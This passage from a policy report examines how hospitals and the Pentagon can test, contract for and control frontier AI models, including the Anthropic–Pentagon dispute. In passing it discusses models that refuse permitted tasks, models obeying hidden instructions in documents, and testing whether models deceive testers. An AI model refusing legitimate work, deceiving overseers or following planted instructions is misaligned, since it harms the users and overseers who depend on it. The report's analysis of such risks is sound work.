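4. **Run both versions side by side.** For two weeks, the nurses see only the old ranking while the new version ranks the same patients out of sight. At 80 patients a day, this covers 1,120 visits. There won't be enough urgent patients to measure sensitivity, but there is about a 67 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one visit in 1,000, such as a patient missing from the list.
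5. **Go back if it fails.** If the new version fails either test, the hospital keeps the old one. If a serious fault appears after the switch, a named person on each shift can return to the old version immediately. If that version has gone, the nurses rank the patients themselves.

### How many urgent cases the test needs

The margin is useful only if the test includes enough cases. Suppose the old version has a sensitivity of 92 percent. The hospital wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing a new version that is 3 points worse, and an 80 percent chance of passing one that is equally good.

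The standard error of the measured difference is √(*V*/*n*), where *n* is the number of urgent cases and *V* is the variance that each case contributes. To limit wrong passes to 5 percent, the measured difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors above a loss of 3 points. For an equally good version to achieve that 80 percent of the time, there must be room for another 0.842 standard errors. The margin of 0.03 therefore has to equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives:

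*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *V* / 0.03² ≈ 6,870 × *V*

If the hospital tests the two versions on separate samples, the variances of the two results add. Each is 0.92 × 0.08, so *V* is 0.1472 and *n* is about 1,010 urgent cases per version.

If both versions rank the same patients, only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. A case counts as +1 if only the new version catches the patient, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. With no true difference, the +1s and −1s balance on average, so *V* is the share of cases on which the versions disagree. If that share is 6 percent, *n* is about 410.

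Testing both versions of a model on the same patients takes far fewer cases because the two versions tend to miss the same people. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 14.7 percent of cases, and using the same patients would no longer reduce the number needed. That could happen when a hospital changes developers, so the hospital should estimate the rate of disagreement from a small trial before it sets the size of the test.

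| Test | Margin | Urgent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 3 points | 1,010 for each version |
| Same cases, 6% disagreement | 3 points | 410 |
| Same cases, 10% disagreement | 3 points | 690 |
| Same cases, 6% disagreement | 2 points | 930 |
| Same cases, 6% disagreement | 1 point | 3,710 |

Suppose the hospital uses 410 cases and the versions disagree on 25 of them. If the old version alone catches 14 of those patients and the new one alone catches 11, the new version passes, because the lower bound on the difference is a loss of about 2.7 points. If the split is 15 to 10, the bound is a loss of about 3.2 points and the new version fails. A change in one patient's classification can reverse the result, so the staff must decide the correct answer for each case before they see either version's ranking.

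An equally good version will still fail one time in five. The hospital could cut that to one in ten with about 570 cases.

A 3-point margin may also be too wide. It could let through a version with 89 percent sensitivity, which would be worse than the nurses it is supposed to help if they catch 90 percent on their own. A 2-point margin avoids this but needs more than twice as many cases. As under an FDA plan, the hospital should also use the saved answers to compare every new version with the first one it approved.

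### What the developer has to agree to

The hospital can choose the margin, label the cases and train the nurses to work without the tool, but the rest of the plan depends partly on whoever runs the model.

| Part of the plan | What the hospital can do alone | What it needs from the developer or cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Record the settings and check for changes | The same model, and notice of changes to filters or the system prompt |
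| Private test set | Collect the cases and save the old answers | A promise not to keep the cases or train on them |
| Margin | Everything | Nothing |
| Side-by-side run | Hide the new ranking and compare the results | Both versions available at once |
| Return to the old version | Stop using the new one | The old version kept running after the switch |

The saved cases make the timetable realistic. At four urgent patients a day, the hospital would need more than three months to collect 410 new urgent cases. If it started when it received 60 days' notice, it would have only about 240 when the notice period ended, and an equally good version would have about a 60 percent chance of passing instead of 80 percent.

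With the cases ready, the comparison might take a week and the side-by-side run another two. The hospital could then switch on day 22, within the Pentagon's 30 days. It would want the old version kept available for perhaps four more weeks in case the new one went wrong, for a total of 49 days. A 60-day notice period would leave 11 days to spare, provided the replacement was already available when the notice arrived.

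## What evidence the seller must hand over

The hospital must retest so much because it doesn't know what the developer changed. The developer's own test results could save the hospital some of that work. An FDA reviewer can demand such evidence from a device manufacturer before the device goes on sale. The Pentagon can demand the same evidence if it paid for the development or if the contract gives it that right. Most other buyers of a frontier model get what the developer chooses to publish.

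### From the FDA's file to the hospital's manual

The draft guidance in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what a manufacturer should send the agency:

- what the device does, who uses it, where it fits into care, and which settings users can change
- its screens, instructions and labeling
- a risk file, including the risk that users misunderstand the output
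- where the training and test data came from, and how the manufacturer kept them apart
- how the model works and how engineers trained it
- test results, broken down by patient group and site
- security tests, including malformed inputs and attempted break-ins

Some files also include a plan for monitoring the device after sale. Reviewers can ask for more, and the manufacturer can't sell the device until they are satisfied. The guidance isn't binding, but AI guidance is reportedly among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

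The public sees much less. For most authorised devices, the FDA publishes a summary, which should describe the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, the patients in them, and how the manufacturer will update the model. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can skip the summary if it promises to send a copy of its submission, with trade secrets and patients' identities removed, to anyone who asks in writing, so a hospital buying such a device should request a copy.

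The hospital also receives the labeling. Under the draft, this should give the study sites, sample sizes, results for important patient groups, compatible equipment and known limitations. It should also help the hospital's technicians avoid mismatches between the hospital's data and the manufacturer's. For example, a column headed "sex" may hold sex at birth in the hospital's records and self-reported sex in the manufacturer's. The labeling is partly for the hospital's director, because the FDA counts administrators who decide how to deploy a device as users of that device.

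Actual summaries fall well short of these recommendations. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had summaries with complete sensitivity and specificity figures, and only about 26 had summaries that reported patients' race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers a longer period, found that 95.5 percent of devices lacked demographic details of the people studied. Reporting improved after 2020, but 80.7 percent of devices still lacked these details.

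A hospital reading the summary can't tell whether the missing figures are confidential or don't exist. More technical detail may not solve this. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that a summary can describe procedures at length and still give outsiders little to base their own assessment on, though they say this hypothesis needs testing. A hospital can require the seller to provide the missing results before it buys the device.

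### Software the manufacturer did not write

A company that builds a triage product on a frontier model can't fully describe the model to the FDA. Device makers have long had a milder version of this problem with operating systems. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999, covers generally available components whose life cycle the device maker doesn't fully control. That definition fits a frontier model, although the FDA was thinking of software like printer libraries. The device maker remains responsible for the whole device.

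The maker should give the FDA the component's exact version, what it does in the device, its expected limitations, the test results and a current list of defects. The maker should also explain how the device will keep the wrong version from running. Ideally, the device checks its software each time it starts and shuts down safely if the version is wrong. A maker that allows several versions should validate the device with each one.

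The FDA expects more evidence if a failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury, before counting any safeguards. The device maker should then show that the component's developer used methods good enough for this medical use, for example by reviewing the developer's design and testing records. The maker should also show how it would keep the device working if the developer changed or stopped supporting the software. If the maker can't get that assurance and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the component may be unsuitable. A triage product would probably face these stricter expectations, because a missed case of sepsis can be fatal.

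Sellers of off-the-shelf software can already send their development records straight to the FDA instead of showing them to customers, so the master files the agency suggested for model developers in 2026 would extend an old practice. A device maker has little recourse if the developer refuses to file one.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, takes a similar approach to general-purpose components and to older software without adequate development records, which it calls "software of unknown provenance." Where a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must specify what the component has to do and what it needs in order to run. The manufacturer must also check the supplier's published faults for any that could cause harm, and plan for updates and obsolescence.

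Two of these requirements, the list of faults and the version check, are hard to apply to a frontier model. A language model's mistakes seldom come as separate bugs that a device maker can reproduce and design around, as it could with an operating system that crashes whenever its disk is full. The model may misjudge one feverish toddler and rank the next correctly. As for the version check, the product can request a model by its version name, but it can't inspect the parameters on the developer's computers, so it can check only the name.

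### Data rights at the Pentagon

At the Pentagon, access to evidence depends largely on who paid to create it. Data rights are the government's license to use the software and technical data that it receives under a contract. For software, the usual arrangements are:

| Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|
| The government | Use, change and share the software for any purpose |
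| Both sides | Use it for any government purpose, including giving it to a rival contractor for government work; after five years, normally, use it for any purpose |
| The contractor | Use it internally, with tight limits on copying and sharing |
| The seller of a commercial product | Whatever the seller's ordinary license allows, unless the two sides negotiate something else |

A program with the right to use data still has to order a copy of the files. A right to share training data is of little use if nobody asked the contractor to deliver it.

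If the Pentagon paid a contractor to build a model for ranking intelligence reports, it could order the training data, the trained parameters and the results of failed tests, and hire a second firm to look for weaknesses. If it subscribes to a frontier model instead, it can typically only send text and receive answers, which is far less access than the department's AI test manual assumes.

The arrangement has a reasonable basis. The developer spent its own money, sells the same model to many customers, and would lose its main advantage if the parameters leaked. The government gets a product it could hardly afford to develop for one task, and the price can be very low. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in 2025 to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. An agency paying 42 cents has little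 leverage to demand training records, though xAI presumably hopes for bigger contracts later.

The Pentagon can negotiate almost all of its data rights under some of the flexible agreements that Hegseth made the default for software. Testers could get better access than under a standard contract, or worse access if the negotiators care mainly about speed.

### Section 1513: protecting the model

A buyer that can't examine a model's parameters still needs to know that nobody has stolen or tampered with them. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act (not the section 1513 proposed for 2027) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then make contractors follow it by amending its acquisition rules or taking similar action.

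The definitions in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) cover source code, parameters, training data, development methods and even the software that evaluates whether a system is trustworthy. The section's framework must deal with disloyal insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. Protection should be proportionate to the risk, and the strictest level should resemble the protection of national security systems. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

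Contractors have to protect all this material, but section 1513 doesn't require them to hand it over. A buyer would presumably see evidence about the contractor's security, perhaps a certificate, since the framework must build on the department's existing certification scheme where feasible. That evidence would support a claim that nobody had altered the triage model, but not a claim about the model's rankings.

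The act sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Pentagon had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but as of early December neither the update nor the framework appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says that a companion provision, section 1512, requires a department-wide AI security policy that also covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its limits).

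### What federal agencies must ask model vendors for

Federal agencies now have to ask for documents when they buy a language model, but for a narrower purpose than safety. President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" requires the models they buy to be truthful on factual questions, admit uncertainty, and stay ideologically neutral. The White House budget office put this into practice in a memo known as M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every solicitation must request four things:

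1. an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses from inappropriate ones
2. a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
3. tutorials or guides for users
4. a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as the model's system prompt, the kinds of output its filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, or any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. They should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

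M-26-04 exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. So it would probably cover the military hospital's triage tool but not the intelligence ranking. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies (McCarter & English, 2026). The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions in May, in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026). The Pentagon's contracting memo, dated 20 October, makes compliance mandatory and supplies three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, wording for solicitations, and wording for contracts. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that each part of the department may adapt the templates to the risk of its purchase.

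These documents would help the hospital with some questions. Information about factual accuracy, for example, would help it judge whether a model might invent an allergy in a summary. But a model can be truthful and neutral and still put a septic patient last. M-26-04 lets agencies use the disclosures to judge offers more broadly if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. The hospital could make missed urgent patients one of its criteria, but it would have to think of that before asking for bids.

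#### Buying through a reseller

Both memos acknowledge that a seller further from the developer will usually have less information. If the hospital buys through a cloud provider or a records company, the answers it gets depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate with that seller.

The seller may have added filters or instructions that the developer doesn't know about, so the hospital needs two sets of documents, one about the model and one about everything the seller built around it. If a question goes unanswered, the hospital should record the gap in its assurance case. It is also useful for the hospital to know if the seller can't find out which version of the model it is selling.

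### How far a system card goes

A system card is a developer's report on a model, usually published at release. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages. Cards often cover matters that an FDA file for an insulin app would not, such as whether a model deceives its testers or could help someone build a weapon.

M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail for a card. Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigned for federal rules on buying AI, points out that a vendor can comply with generic answers. GPT-5's card described the training data only in broad categories, like public internet content and material from partners. The card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias". She also objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that users' complaints may go only to the vendor. Developers have since replaced those models, but her criticism that there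 is no minimum still applies.

| Question about a triage tool | FDA reviewer's file | Model's system card |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | A stated use, with users and setting | General work, with some prohibited uses |
| How often does it miss urgent patients? | Test results for that use | Usually no answer |
| Whose data trained it? | Sources, sites and patient groups, if the device maker has them | Broad categories |
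| Does it follow hidden instructions? | Security tests of the product | Often test results for the model |
| Who checked the evidence? | FDA reviewers | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |

A reviewer can also ask questions and refuse to proceed without answers. Suppose a card reports that a model resisted 99 percent of hidden instructions. A reviewer would want to know how many attempts the testers made, who wrote the instructions, and whether the developer had trained the model on similar ones. A hospital could email the developer the same questions, but the developer would have no duty to reply.

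A developer can also run 60 tests and publish only the 40 that make the model look best, and a reader of the model card would have no way to know. A device manufacturer that did the same could be committing a crime if it knowingly concealed important results from the FDA.

A good card can replace much of the general security evidence in a regulator's file, but almost none of the evidence about how the model does a particular job. That makes it more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. If a card shows that a model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, the hospital can reject the model without testing it. Even if the card is excellent, the hospital still has to find out how the model ranks patients. The hospital should also ask for a new card, or at least a list of changes, with each new version.

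### Bringing in outside assessors

An outside assessor could ask the questions that a buyer can't. President Trump took a step toward this on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies must develop classified tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

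According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short, and that the order relies on existing budgets. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so they would not help a hospital choose a triage model even if it could see the results.

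#### The Federation of American Scientists' plan

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside check. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Developers can't see the classified tests or confirm that their competitors face the same ones, which gives them less reason to volunteer. Liu also criticizes the lack of published criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage that could go to well-connected companies.

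She proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centers, which are independently run institutions that do technical work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. A center would test each model on an isolated network and report each threshold as exceeded, not exceeded, or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

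The full memo, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. About 38 to 58 full-time staff would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million after the first year. Liu acknowledges that these figures are rough. Even 30 evaluations would not quite cover the 32 new versions a year that the Pentagon's eight vendors could release, though many might not need this kind of test.

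The plan adds another step to a 30-day window. The centers are also less independent than they first appear, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors them. A center that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than having one office do both jobs. That seems right, provided the NSA must explain in writing any decision that goes against a center's findings. GAO has raised concerns about how the government oversees such centers and awards them work without competition. Liu replies that these are management problems, which don't make the centers' technical work worse.

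Liu thinks NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with developers, has too small a budget to do the assessments at the volume and speed required. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded center that would evaluate models and develop benchmarks for the Department of Commerce. The center would be more independent of the Pentagon, but somebody would first have to fund and staff it.

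Liu models the separation of tester and decision-maker on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Much of FedRAMP's value comes from letting many agencies reuse one security assessment. A county hospital can't reuse a classified report to the NSA. If the same centers also published unclassified results on data leaks and hidden instructions, ordinary buyers could use those results directly in their assurance cases.

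## What the seller may forbid, change or switch off

Even when a buyer has good evidence about a model, the seller may forbid the intended use, or later change or withdraw the model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the main test so far of how much control a seller keeps. The two sides agreed on most uses of Claude but disagreed about two that Anthropic wanted to forbid.

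### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The fullest public account is a court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated those terms as a security risk.

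That fall the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

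Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

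On 1 May, the Pentagon cleared additional vendors for its most highly classified networks. Under Hegseth's January order, their contracts should all permit any lawful use.

Replacing Claude took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed, which ended on 1 September. Michael expected the last tenth of the classified work to move off Claude by the end of that month. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, not to its models.

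### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. The government had appealed to the Ninth Circuit by 2 April, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

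The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict". On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

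| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason | Anthropic can't reach a model after delivery, and the government acted on its dislike of criticism | Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work as needed |
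| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon excluded a company that refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

The courts differed partly because they emphasised different kinds of control. A developer can shape what a model refuses through training, even if it has no access to the model after delivery. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a delivered model. The D.C. Circuit looked at how Anthropic trains Claude before delivery to refuse some tasks, and noted that such limits had blocked government users more than once. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

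The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, despite Anthropic's win in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports that the request was still undecided on 20 November. He expects the court to accept because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. CCIA, a trade group, worries in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what counts as a supply chain risk.

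### Anthropic's case for limits

Anthropic's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer learns from training and testing where its model fails.
2. Anthropic's tests indicate that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.
3. A seller may refuse to supply a product for a use it can't safely perform.
4. So Anthropic may exclude those uses without claiming any authority over military operations.

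In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. Such limits are like a radio manufacturer's warning against using its product below −30°C, which tells the army about the product without trying to command the army. The developer's warning deserves extra weight because the Pentagon has no settled test for generative models that could prove it wrong.

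But reliability explains only one of the two limits well. A more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and Anthropic would presumably still object to it, though the company did also warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Those are moral and political reasons, and knowing how a model fails gives a company no special authority on them.

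Anthropic can reply that a company needs no special authority to turn down business. That is true, but the argument relies on the freedom to choose one's customers, not on evidence about the product. A limit based purely on reliability should also state what test result would lift it. The two sides could in principle agree on such a test for autonomous weapons, but it is hard to imagine one for surveillance.

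### The government's case for all lawful purposes

The government starts from the chain of command:

1. The Constitution and the law leave military decisions to elected leaders and the commanders under them.
2. If some lawful uses need a supplier's consent, the supplier shares in those decisions.
3. Commanders in the middle of an operation can't wait for consent or risk a refusal.
4. So the Pentagon should buy only models that it may use for every lawful purpose.

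Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to that use. Still, a commander would reasonably dislike having to find out whether a vendor objects. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

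A contract that permits every lawful use doesn't make a model dependable. The model can still refuse a permitted task because of its training, or do it wrong. A commander may lawfully act on a model's advice about a target even if the model misidentifies one target in five. The Pentagon has to test any company's model, including for refusals, to find out whether it will perform. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

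The argument justifies buying from another vendor, but not treating Anthropic as a likely saboteur. For that, the government needed evidence about the company's conduct. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude.

It also matters who decides what is lawful. In a dispute about surveillance, the government would be interpreting limits on its own power, often in secret. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration's AI policy pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits into law, where they would bind every vendor's customers equally.

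### NSPM-11's ban on interference

Three months after the break with Anthropic, the president signed NSPM-11. It tells agencies to make sure that no company has the "capability" to block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if personnel rely on that system in their missions. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as a ban on kill switches.

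The word "capability" matters because a seller that promises not to switch a model off can still do so. The rule's effect therefore depends on where the model runs.

| Kind of control | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | A model on its developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals from training | Fixed until a new model replaces it | The developer can replace the model |
| Filters and monitoring | Software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything | The developer can read requests and block answers, if its terms allow |
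| Usage policy | Anthropic can't enforce it technically | The developer can suspend an account |
| Shutting it down | Anthropic can't | The developer can |

According to the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov already met most of the standard, at least as far as Anthropic was concerned. A model running on its developer's computers can't meet a strict reading of the standard, and moving it to another company's cloud only partly helps, because that company could also turn off the servers. If "contractual clauses" are enough, a vendor could comply just by signing a contract.

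For a tool like the intelligence ranking, the safest arrangement would be a copy of the model on government computers, plus a second vendor's model that testers have already checked. For travel claims, a contractual promise is probably enough.

#### The termination clause

To enforce the rule, NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. An agency can end a contract for default if the company failed to do what it promised, and the company may then owe damages. It can also end a contract for convenience, which requires no fault, but it must usually pay for work already done.

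An agency may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. Its head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The wording suggests that a single outage or disagreement wouldn't count. But the policies cover ideological bias and unlawful surveillance as well as switching models off, so a vendor could lose its contracts on several grounds. The clause is also a weak remedy for its main target, because ending the contract won't bring back a model that a company has just disabled in the middle of an operation. The threat can only deter companies beforehand, and only if they want the business.

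### Could the rule delay a safety fix?

Suppose a developer discovers at 2 a.m. that a phrase in an intelligence report makes its model rank the report last. The developer could block the phrase within an hour, but a new filter may count as a material change, and the memorandum doesn't define "materially". *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's fact sheet, describes the rule as requiring "prior approval". If 500 reports arrive each day and approval takes three days, the staff would rank 1,500 reports using a model with a known fault. If an official on call can approve the fix in four hours, the number falls to about 80.

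The government has good reason to want a say, because a filter written in a hurry might also block ordinary reports about explosives, and the developer wouldn't know that an operation was under way. The rule may add little delay for Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't patch a delivered model. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include fixing faults, but its public text sets out no emergency procedure. Agencies could write one into their contracts. They could approve certain fixes in advance, as the FDA does with some device changes, if the vendor runs an agreed test and can reverse the change. For other fixes, an official would have a few hours to decide. The vendor should always be free to warn users immediately, so a commander can stop relying on the model while the official decides.

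### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, has also proposed a clause. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic. That draft was closer to the Pentagon's demand than to the later ban on interference. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the vendor's terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that it also added duties for managing changes.

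The draft also prohibited systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) notes that the draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it seemed to target filters added after training. But Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that safety training is hard to separate from the rest of a model. A vendor could remove every filter and still break the clause if its model declined a request.

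The GSA delayed the clause after industry complaints and published a new version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found that the new version pulled back from the broad license. Agencies would have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. The new version focuses on protecting data. It was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

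### Labels, off-label use and recalls

A manufacturer can promote a medical device only for the uses the FDA has authorised, but a doctor may lawfully use it for another purpose ("off-label") if that is right for the patient. For example, doctors have often treated leg arteries with stents authorised for bile ducts. Federal law generally keeps the FDA from interfering with such decisions, though a doctor who makes a careless one can still be sued for malpractice.

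In medicine, the seller states what the evidence supports, including uses to avoid, and the professional decides how to use the product. This arrangement would have given each side in the Anthropic dispute part of what it wanted. Anthropic could have labeled Claude as unfit for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could have used it for them anyway and taken responsibility for the result.

The comparison with off-label prescribing favors the government less than it first seems to. An off-label decision usually concerns one patient, whom the doctor examines and who can refuse, whereas the people a government watches or targets cannot. The freedom to prescribe off-label also protects doctors from the regulator without obliging a company to sell, and medical companies sometimes refuse lawful uses. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the distribution of several drugs to keep them out of lethal injections,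 which were legal in many states.

Medical device recalls work almost the opposite way from NSPM-11. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault can start correcting or removing its device without asking the FDA first, and generally has 10 working days to report what it did. The FDA can order a recall if the company won't act and the device is likely to cause serious harm. But a recall usually reaches a hospital as a notice, which gives staff a chance to move a patient to another machine, whereas a developer that hosts a model can shut it off between one patient and the next.

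### Terms an ordinary buyer can get

A county hospital can't threaten a developer with the Defense Production Act. If it buys an ordinary chat account, it will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. A large contract, or one through a major cloud provider, leaves more room to negotiate. Buying from a smaller supplier doesn't always help, because that supplier may itself depend on what Baker Botts calls a "non-negotiable click-through API agreement" with the developer. The supplier can't safely promise that a model will stay available without the same promise from the developer.

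| Term | Likely answer | If the seller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation that the planned use is allowed | Often yes | Save a dated copy of the usage policy |
| No new prohibited uses during the contract | Possible in a large contract | Ask for the right to leave without a penalty |
| Notice and time to fix a problem before suspension | Possible, with exceptions for emergencies and crime | Keep a second model tested and ready |
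| Notice within a day of any emergency fix | Possible | Rerun a set of test cases every morning |
| A veto over safety fixes | Very unlikely | Run a downloaded model |
| Permission for any lawful use | Very unlikely | Choose a vendor whose limits don't affect the task |

The first term is easy for the seller to meet and can prevent a nasty surprise. A developer may allow medical uses only if a qualified person reviews the output. The hospital's triage tool would meet that condition while nurses check the ranking, but not if the hospital later let the software send patients straight to a treatment room. Such a limit is also useful evidence for the hospital, because it may reflect failures the developer has seen elsewhere.

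The hospital shouldn't want a veto over safety fixes to a triage tool. If the developer finds that its model overlooks sepsis, it should be able to stop the tool immediately, since the nurses can rank the patients themselves. But if the developer wants to suspend the tool over an unpaid bill, the hospital should ask for 30 days to pay first.

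## Monitoring and reporting failures after deployment

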